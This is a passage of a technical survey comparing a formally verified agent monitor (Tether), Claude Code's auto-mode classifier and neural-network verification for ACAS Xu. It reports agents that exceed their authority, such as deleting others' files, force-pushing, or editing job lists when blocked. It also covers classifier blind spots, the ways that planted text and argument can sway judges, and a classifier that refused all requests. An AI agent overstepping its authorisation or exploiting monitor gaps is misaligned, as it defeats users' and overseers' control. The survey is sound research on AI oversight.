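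The translation layer must include every flow of data in the list of actions. Unlike the fraud rule, this requirement could be written down exactly. A proof would need a formal model of Linux, as the no-crash proofs for open-source libraries did, that covers every way of moving data between files, processes and the network. Proving this would take a lot of work, but AI provers have recently made this kind of work easier.

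People also supply the labels. Under the tested policy, a file that nobody has labelled counts as Public and Trusted. If the user forgets to mark the inventory as Sensitive, the agent may upload it even though every theorem still holds.

A monitor for industrial robots has the same boundary in a simpler form. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a Lean program for robots that share a workspace with people. The program compares readings, such as the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed and the force of any contact, with fixed thresholds. From these comparisons it computes one of four risk levels and then selects an action.

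| Risk level | Action |
|---|---|
| safe | continue |
| warning | reduce speed |
| danger | protective stop |
| emergency | emergency stop |

One theorem states that the robot continues at full operation only if the risk level is "safe". Another states that the monitor always picks the mildest action that its policy permits at the current level. Both theorems only relate the action to the level, so they hold for any thresholds, even a warning distance of zero, and would hold even if the risk calculation always returned "safe". Rashid also proves some properties of the calculation itself, for instance that an additional violation never lowers the risk level, and Lean confirms the expected result in seven sample scenarios. But the proof doesn't show that a sensor measures distance correctly or that a given distance is safe. Rashid leaves the thresholds to whoever installs the monitor, and has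 not yet connected it to a physical robot.

### Results on recorded runs

The team tested Tether on two collections of recorded agent runs, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do system administration and software engineering on Linux machines. The agent does only its assigned task in a harmless run, but also pursues a forbidden side task in a harmful one. Tether replayed each run step by step.

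For comparison, the team gave the same runs to an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode. In this mode, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in these tests) reads each proposed action and decides whether to block it. They tested it first with its default rules, then with Tether's policy and labels added to its instructions. Each cell below gives the share of harmful runs caught, followed by the false alarm rate.

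| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100%, 2.3% | 100%, 5.0% | 100%, 4.7% |
| Language model, default rules | 86.9%, 35.3% | 97.9%, 5.7% | 91.6%, 9.7% |
| Language model, given the policy | 82.4%, 14.7% | 98.6%, 1.7% | 89.2%, 3.5% |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and raised a false alarm on 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones. The language model missed 29 harmful runs with its default rules and 37 with the written policy, even though the policy specified exactly what to forbid. *Tether* attributes the extra misses to the model's inconsistency. The policy listed the permitted network addresses, but the model sometimes let the agent contact others. It could also give different verdicts on the same run when the team repeated the test. There is no benefit in using a language model to check whether an address is on a list, since a few lines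 of ordinary code can do it.

Tether raised more false alarms than the language model did when given the policy, 74 against 55 overall. On LinuxArena, Tether raised 69 and the model raised 23, and the model missed only two of the 145 harmful runs. An operator who wanted to avoid interruptions might reasonably prefer the model there.

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it had contacted an address that the task did not mention. The team considers these 57 denials correct, and many users would probably agree. The remaining 17 come from conservative assumptions in the translation layer. For example, a command that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file, including the secret ones, so Tether assumes that the agent has read them all. If only these 17 count as errors, Tether's false alarm rate is about 1%. The language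 model's rate might also fall by the same count, so this doesn't settle the comparison.

Even a false alarm rate of a few percent matters, because harmful runs are rare in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 runs Tether would stop the 100 harmful ones and about 4,650 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false. *Tether* acknowledges this problem and suggests that some denials could become questions to the user.

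The perfect score of 344 out of 344 does not rule out a small miss rate on new runs. It also covers only runs that were "in scope", meaning that every action ran in the foreground, Tether could record it, and one of the 11 abstract actions could represent it. The team removed the other runs before the comparison, including those in which the harm lies in the content of what the agent wrote, where a language model has its main advantage.

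The team also refined the policy on the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, and the team tried them on benchmark runs and checked the invariants in Lean, repeating this until the policy satisfied every invariant without blocking too many harmless runs. *Tether* does not describe holding out any runs for a final test. The perfect score therefore shows that a policy of 24 rules can separate these harmful runs from nearly all of these harmless ones. It is weaker evidence of how the policy would do on tasks that were not used to develop it. The language model with its default rules was not refined on the benchmarks in this way.

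Two features of the experiment limit this worry. The team used the same 24 rules for more than 400 tasks, which leaves less room for tailoring than a separate policy for each would. They adjusted the labels and the lists of permitted addresses from task to task, but based these changes on the description of the assigned task and used no information about the harmful one. Outside a benchmark, somebody would have to do this labelling for every new job. *Tether* notes that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took the security community around five years to develop.

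The prototype is also not yet ready for everyday use. Its tracer slowed the experiments, and it can read encrypted web traffic only for the benchmarks' simulated websites.

### Runs that turn on content

*Tether* also examines what the monitor could do with the runs that were out of scope for the main comparison. It reports that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required someone to judge the content of what the agent did. The paper gives no counts behind these percentages, but its wording suggests that they are shares of the out-of-scope runs rather than of each whole benchmark, so it would be wrong to conclude that Tether can handle three quarters of everything an agent does.

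A further 36.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena involved background processes or databases. Tether cannot yet follow data through these, but it can detect when an agent uses them and either block the action or prompt the user. Blocking all use of them would also stop many honest tasks, and the team reports no false alarm rate for this stricter policy. This is an engineering gap, since better tracing could follow background processes and new abstract actions could describe database queries.

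The engine cannot always judge a run correctly when the harm depends on the content of an action. The translation layer turns a run *x* into a list of abstract actions, *t*(*x*), and for given starting labels the engine's verdict depends only on that list. If an honest run *x* and a harmful run *y* have the same starting labels and *t*(*x*) = *t*(*y*), the engine must give them the same verdict, so it either misses *y* or raises a false alarm on *x*. Such pairs are easy to find. For example, an agent assigned to improve a program has permission to edit the program's source file, and an edit that repairs a fault and an edit that introduces one both reach the engine as "write to this file".

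A more detailed translation could include the text of the edit, so that the engine would receive different input for the two runs. But the policy would still need a rule defining which edits are harmful, and nobody can write that predicate any more than the one for fraud. A policy could forbid all edits to the file, but then the agent could not do its job.

*Tether* suggests adding a trained classifier to the translation layer. The classifier would read the edit and report an abstract action such as "harmful change", and the policy would deny that action. Lean could prove that the engine denies every change the classifier reports as harmful. The guarantee would depend on the classifier being right, just as Ray's theorem depends on an error-free oracle.

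## Claude Code's auto mode: a language model as the monitor

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user to approve most commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many have stopped reading them. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode for Claude Code* on 24 March that Anthropic had launched auto mode, in which a second language model, called the classifier, reviews commands in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions.

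### One command through the monitor

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a parallel version of the code.) The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names, and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. According to this post and the current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the deletion goes through these steps:

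1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids the command, that rule normally decides. Otherwise, Claude Code lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. The listing of branches passes here, but the deletion goes on to the classifier.
2. The classifier answers "yes" or "no" to whether it should block the command, with no reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "no", the command runs.
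3. If it answers "yes", it gets the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before giving a verdict.
4. If the verdict is still to block, the command doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

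If the classifier returns no readable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. It also does not receive the results of commands, because a web page or file could contain text planted by an attacker. Anthropic tested a version that included both, and it did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Without the explanations and results, however, the classifier often cannot tell whether "job abc123" belongs to the user or to a colleague.

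The monitor's instructions are several pages of English. A fixed part explains how to work out what a command really does and what the user has authorised. Three other parts, which an organisation can edit, list the trusted servers and repositories, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

### Anthropic's measurements

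With the launch version, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published these results:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands and other tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | false alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

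The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can cancel a block but never add one. It removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also more than doubled the miss rate on overeager actions, to 17%. That rate is based on so few cases that its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, so these figures don't measure how well the classifier handles them.

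Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human testers. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment, and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Real users might do somewhat better, since the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, but the gap is very large.

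The same post describes a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from patching known cases. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models through planted text succeeded with auto mode on. This result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

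These results are a good reason to use auto mode instead of no monitor or a tired human monitor. They do not prove that auto mode will judge the next command correctly, because a miss rate is measured on cases that somebody has collected and labelled.

### A rule written in English

The two-state monitor needed a six-row table for the file rule. Auto mode's rules contain phrases that no such table could define. For instance, the classifier blocks a change that redirects traffic to an outside server that "doesn't fit the task". To approve a dangerous action, the user must name it along with "the specific thing that makes it dangerous".

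Rules like these have no fixed meaning apart from how the model reads them, and the reading can depend on the wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had language models judge recorded agent sessions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They then reworded the policy, for example by moving its exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each rewording left the meaning unchanged. Since verdicts also vary when nothing changes, the team measured

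excess flip rate = (share of verdicts that change after rewording) − (share that change on a plain rerun)

Across four smaller models, the excess flip rate from rewording reached 9.1%. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases, where the human labels did not depend on how strict the policy was. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the models did use the policy. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. The study did not include auto mode's own classifier.

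### The same case, judged twice

The policy engine in Tether gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same actions and labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that auto mode's classifier can give different verdicts on the same action. They recorded 24 actions by Claude Code that went beyond what the user had authorised, and had the classifier judge them three times under the original requests. It missed 13 of them the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third.

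A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but some variation remains. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four models at temperature zero as judges of chatbot answers, ten times on each item. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The likely cause is that servers group requests in varying ways, which changes how tiny rounding errors add up, though Ayyagari did not isolate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rates of two older models from 13.3% to 2.8% and from 13.9% to 7.9%.

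The verdicts that flip tend to be close calls, which is somewhat reassuring, but those are also the cases where a user most needs a monitor. Running the classifier several times and taking the majority verdict would make the result more consistent, but it would use more compute and would not make the verdict correct.

Arguing with a model changes its verdicts much more often than chance does. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on deliberately borderline items. Repeating the question or making meaningless changes to it altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, altered 25% to 71%, mostly away from the right answer. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier.

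### Other workloads, and who decides what is correct

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode a month after its launch on 128 tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as a request to cancel some stale jobs on a shared cluster. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 out-of-bounds actions it reviewed. Its false alarm rate was 32%.

The miss rate for the whole system was even higher, at 81%, because many actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for cancelling a job was unavailable, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Auto mode lets through edits inside the project folder, so 51 forbidden edits passed without review. Auto mode therefore did not meet the Anderson panel's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.

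Ji and colleagues stress that their 70% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks on which the authorised and forbidden targets were close to each other. Neither figure gives the rate for another company's work. Since launch, Anthropic has made Claude Sonnet 5 the default classifier and added many rules, so the launch figures describe an earlier version of the monitor.

What the 70% measures is also disputed. Ji and colleagues derived the correct answers from a fixed policy covering the ticket number, the owner and the part of the cluster, a process they describe as mechanical and "not subjective". A language model then labelled each action against those answers, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions.

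Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions that counted as out of bounds, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

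The team then added one sentence to each request stating the missing limits. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 to 2, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. So a large part of the original miss rate came from limits that the requests had left out. The miss rate also depends on a judgement about how assistants should behave. One can still argue that a careful assistant should ask before deleting files that may belong to a colleague, even if the request doesn't say so.

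When the team replaced Claude Code's classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer any second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor is most useful if it is right in the cases where the agent is wrong. Suppose that the agent and the monitor each misjudge 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. In general, if each has error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

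*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With ρ = 0.25, this is 3.25%, more than three times as many. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this correlation for pairs of models that judged the same claims from text. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot.

In auto mode, the agent and the classifier that monitors it come from the same model family. If the default classifier is unavailable, Anthropic usually substitutes the session's own model, so the two can be the same network. The misses that Anthropic examined also look like errors the two would share. In most of them, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, and an overeager agent makes much the same mistake about the same message. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither of Anthropic's posts measures how often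 the agent and the classifier err together.

A separate call that shows the same model a command to review may still catch what the model missed while acting. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but do correct the same error when somebody else presents it. Models also do not always favour text from their own family. In a control experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge with the same weights as the writer showed no such preference.

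### Can anyone check the reasoning?

The second stage writes out its reasoning, which looks a little like a proof. But a proof assistant can check a proof because each step follows a rule about the form of the statements. Take a step from the proof for the file rule:

- The state is clean.
- If the state is clean, the record contains no read.
- Therefore the record contains no read.

The checker only has to confirm that the first line matches the "if" part of the second and that the conclusion matches the rest. It would also accept the step with a nonsense word in place of "clean".

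The misses that Anthropic describes come from steps like this: "The user asked for the pull request to be cleaned up, so the user agreed to a force-push." (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and a force-push overwrites the shared history.) The second half does not follow logically from the first. Lean would accept the step if we added the premise "if a user asks for a clean-up, the user agrees to a force-push", but that premise is false, and Lean cannot detect that. Whoever checks the reasoning has to judge the premise, which is the judgement the monitor was supposed to make.

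The written reasons also may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing something that should not matter, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions it. *Jagged Judges* cites 2026 work by Betley and colleagues in which a model's values and the surrounding context swayed its answers, but its stated reasoning did not disclose this.

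The closest evidence about permission monitors comes from Codex, whose checker outputs two ratings before its verdict, one for how well the user authorised the action and one for how risky it is. Yang and colleagues collected these ratings for 84 out-of-bounds actions after stating the limits in the requests.

| Checker's own ratings | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| authorised | 6 | 0 |
| poorly authorised, medium risk | 16 | 14 |
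| poorly authorised, high risk | 0 | 46 |
| authorisation not rated, high risk | 0 | 2 |

In 54 cases, each pair of ratings always came with the same verdict. The other 30 cases all had the same pair of ratings, but only about half were approved, so something besides the ratings must have determined the verdict. A keyword search found that 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale. This may well be why they were approved, but the search shows only that the words were there. To test it, someone would have to make the same action irreversible and see whether the verdict changed.

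Auto mode often leaves no reasoning to examine. The first stage produces none, and at the launch rates that stage accounted for about four in ten of the overeager actions the classifier missed. When the classifier blocks an action, the reason it returns in most sessions is just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

Written reasoning still gives developers leads to follow up. Anthropic could not have learned from verdicts alone that its classifier recognised dangers but misjudged whether the user had consented.

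### What a written rule leaves out

The argument for accepting such an uncertain monitor is that many rules, like the fraud rule, have no exact form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules that developers had written in CLAUDE.md files with the permission controls built into Claude Code. An automatic count found a matching control for only 16.6% of the rules, and a manual check showed that most of those matches were wrong. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which Claude Code's permission patterns do not inspect.

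Other rules depend on what the user wanted. Anthropic describes an employee who asked for read-only access to billing data, and an agent that tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The same command would have been fine if the employee had asked for full control. Auto mode detected the mismatch, which no fixed list of commands can do. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) builds a benchmark from such pairs, in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes, for example because someone has withdrawn permission.

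The improvement Yang and colleagues got from adding one sentence also counts in favour of these monitors, because nobody had to translate the sentence into a formal language. But a typical sentence restricted deletions to files in a given environment, owned by a given person and belonging to a given component. A short program with access to the file records could check such explicit limits exactly.

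According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier will block attempts to push code to the server. But the classifier rereads that instruction from the conversation before each action, so the block can be lost if Claude Code drops that message to save space in a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs. The rule matches only the text of a command, so it does not cover a script that pushes the code another way.

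## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a small neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and once a second issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first computed the best advisory for each situation and stored the answers in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

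The prototype is a learned monitor, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, but researchers have proved exact statements about what it does.

### A property in words and in inequalities

There is one network for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine options). Each network takes five numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning |
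|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| v_own | the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second |
| v_int | the intruder's speed, in feet per second |

The network outputs a score for each advisory, and the lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In inequalities, it is that whenever

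1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

at least one of the four turns has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

Unlike the fraud rule, the property can be translated this way because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. "Directly ahead" becomes "within 0.06 radians", or about 3.4 degrees. Another engineer might prefer 5 degrees, but both engineers would know exactly which situations each version covers.

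An exact property can still be the wrong one. The second property was that if the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. Katz and colleagues reported that 35 of the 36 networks they checked violated it, but then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

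### Two neurons by hand

Each network consists of weighted sums and 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them are enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic covers every x at once by tracking the lowest and highest values that each quantity can take. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x, which prevents them from both outputting 1.

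Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In each half y is at most 1, and the halves together cover every x, which proves the property.

The split works because it fixes each ReLU as either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its largest value exactly. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

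Branch and bound avoids most of these cases:

1. Compute bounds on the scores over the whole region of inputs. If the bounds prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, search the region for an input that breaks the property. If there is one, the property is false.
3. If neither step gives an answer, split on a ReLU that could still be on or off, or cut the range of an input in two. Then repeat the procedure on each part.

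Many ReLUs never need a split. If the number entering a ReLU is always between 2 and 5, for example, the ReLU is on throughout the region. Each split also tightens the bounds on later layers, which fixes more ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that once they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed all the others.

Better bounds save further splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

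y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the property follows without any split. The best current tools use linear bound propagation, which carries lines like these through the whole network, and split only where the lines are too loose.

### The worst case, and the first proofs

No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input breaks a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input is an easy way to check whether it breaks the property, but a polynomial-time algorithm that always found such an input when one existed would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known ones.

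Their proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to make every clause true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, and the total reaches *n* only if every clause is true. A tool that could always quickly decide whether the total can reach *n* could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. (The full proof adds ReLUs that force each input to be close to 0 or 1.)

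This is a worst-case result, and networks trained to steer aircraft can be much easier to verify. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built, took just under eight hours to prove the third property for all 42 networks they checked. It needed 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network. The first property limits the "clear of conflict" score when a slow intruder is far away. Reluplex took more than four and a half days to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

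### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers have held a yearly competition for such tools since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in the latest round, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers gave each tool a series of instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool had to prove the property or produce a counterexample within that time.

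ACAS Xu had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all of them. The published run times appear to follow the order of the properties and networks. If so, the French tool PyRAT proved the first property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. The seventh property, on which Reluplex had run out of time, is false, and the winning tool found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Katz and colleagues had checked the second property on 36 networks and reported that it fails on 35. It fails on 34, so Reluplex was probably wrong about one of them.

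The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, solved 3,108. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won the year before, against six other tools on 16 groups.

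Some of the properties required an image classifier to give the same answer after small changes to a picture. Others required the predicted settings for a power grid to stay within physical limits, or the estimated size of a database query's result to grow when the query becomes broader. One group concerned the stability of a controller for a small drone.

The 94% depends heavily on which instances the organisers included. Almost a third involve tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The winner solved 38 of 60 instances in a group chosen to include hard cases. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, but each property covers only small changes to a single photograph. The language models that Wadhwa and colleagues examined are about 30 to 500 times larger than VGG-16.

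### Who checks the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, because the competition does not require a tool to output the proof. The organisers mark such a claim as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked wrong, 1,135 answers in total. Of these, 955 came from a new tool called Agate, whose developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner had one, in a group of instances designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

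A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some that nobody caught. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while the competition's winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose tools that claim false proofs. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong elsewhere. Its 200 proofs may be a real advance or the result of a bug, and the competition provides no way to tell which.

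The verifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base for properties like those of ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for each verifier to output a proof that another program can check, as Lean checks the proofs about Tether.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

The proof for the two-neuron network treats x as an exact number, but computers usually store a network's numbers to about seven significant digits and round after every operation. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. If a proof in exact arithmetic leaves only a tiny margin between two scores, rounding can reverse their order, and the network may then give the advisory that the proof ruled out.

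The verifier has the same problem, because it also computes with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues chose rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated error and reset its calculations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also prove a slightly stronger property, with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but they need a reliable limit on that error.

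Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount. This meant that one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region. In 2026, the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of standard software and applied stricter rules:

- The input has to lie exactly within the permitted region.
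- If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its answer against other tools.

These rules make the scoring repeatable, but they do not remove the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, because the organisers' own check uses rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another machine could give a different answer in cases very close to the limit.

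### What "locally robust" means

Many of the networks in the competition take images, and nobody can write "this picture shows a stop sign" as inequalities on the brightness of pixels. For such networks, researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance δ, if it gives the same answer for every input *x′* with

|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ δ for every component *i*

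For a photograph, this means that changing each pixel by up to δ cannot alter the network's answer. The property can be stated without defining what a stop sign is, because it only compares the network's answers with each other.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network, with five values of δ. At three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same for every δ up to 0.1, the largest they tried. At the other two, it found a nearby input with a different advisory when δ was 0.05, but proved that none exists when δ is 0.025.

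Local robustness does not show that the answer is right. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be locally robust at every input. No useful network can be locally robust everywhere, because the advisory has to change at some point as an intruder approaches, and the inputs just before and after that point are almost identical.

Local robustness is more informative when a person has already confirmed the network's answer. If a photograph shows a stop sign and the network classifies it as one, a proof of local robustness shows that the network is also right about every version of the photograph with changes too small to matter. The proof does not cover other photographs. One of the vision transformers in the competition classifies only about 60% of its test images correctly. For an image it misclassifies, a proof of local robustness would show only that the network keeps giving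 a wrong answer.

### Proved properties and real collisions

The ACAS Xu properties do concern right and wrong advice, but proving them is far from proving that the aircraft avoids collisions. The third property covers two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,900 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second. A network could therefore satisfy this property and still start every turn too late.

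*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines collisions themselves by combining the same prototype networks with equations for how the aircraft move. This is close to Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify the whole vehicle. Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that immediately obeys every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

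They worked backwards from the collisions. They first rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks had finitely many possible inputs. For each colliding state, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those earlier states would produce the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state was left or they reached one in which the intruder was still out of range. In the second case, they had found a complete path to a collision.

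The search usually found such a path in less than a minute, and aircraft controlled by the original networks, without the rounding, collided too. In one case, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving clear of its path, and the network turns the aircraft back into that path.

Random testing can easily miss cases like these. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at a constant shared altitude, they found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. When the altitude difference was changing, most batches of 1.5 million contained none, although their search had shown that such collisions exist.

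They did prove safety for part of the range: if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound, no path leads to a collision. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It covers only the version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so an operator would have to fly that version to have the guarantee.

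## Guardrail classifiers: what has been proved about filters for language models

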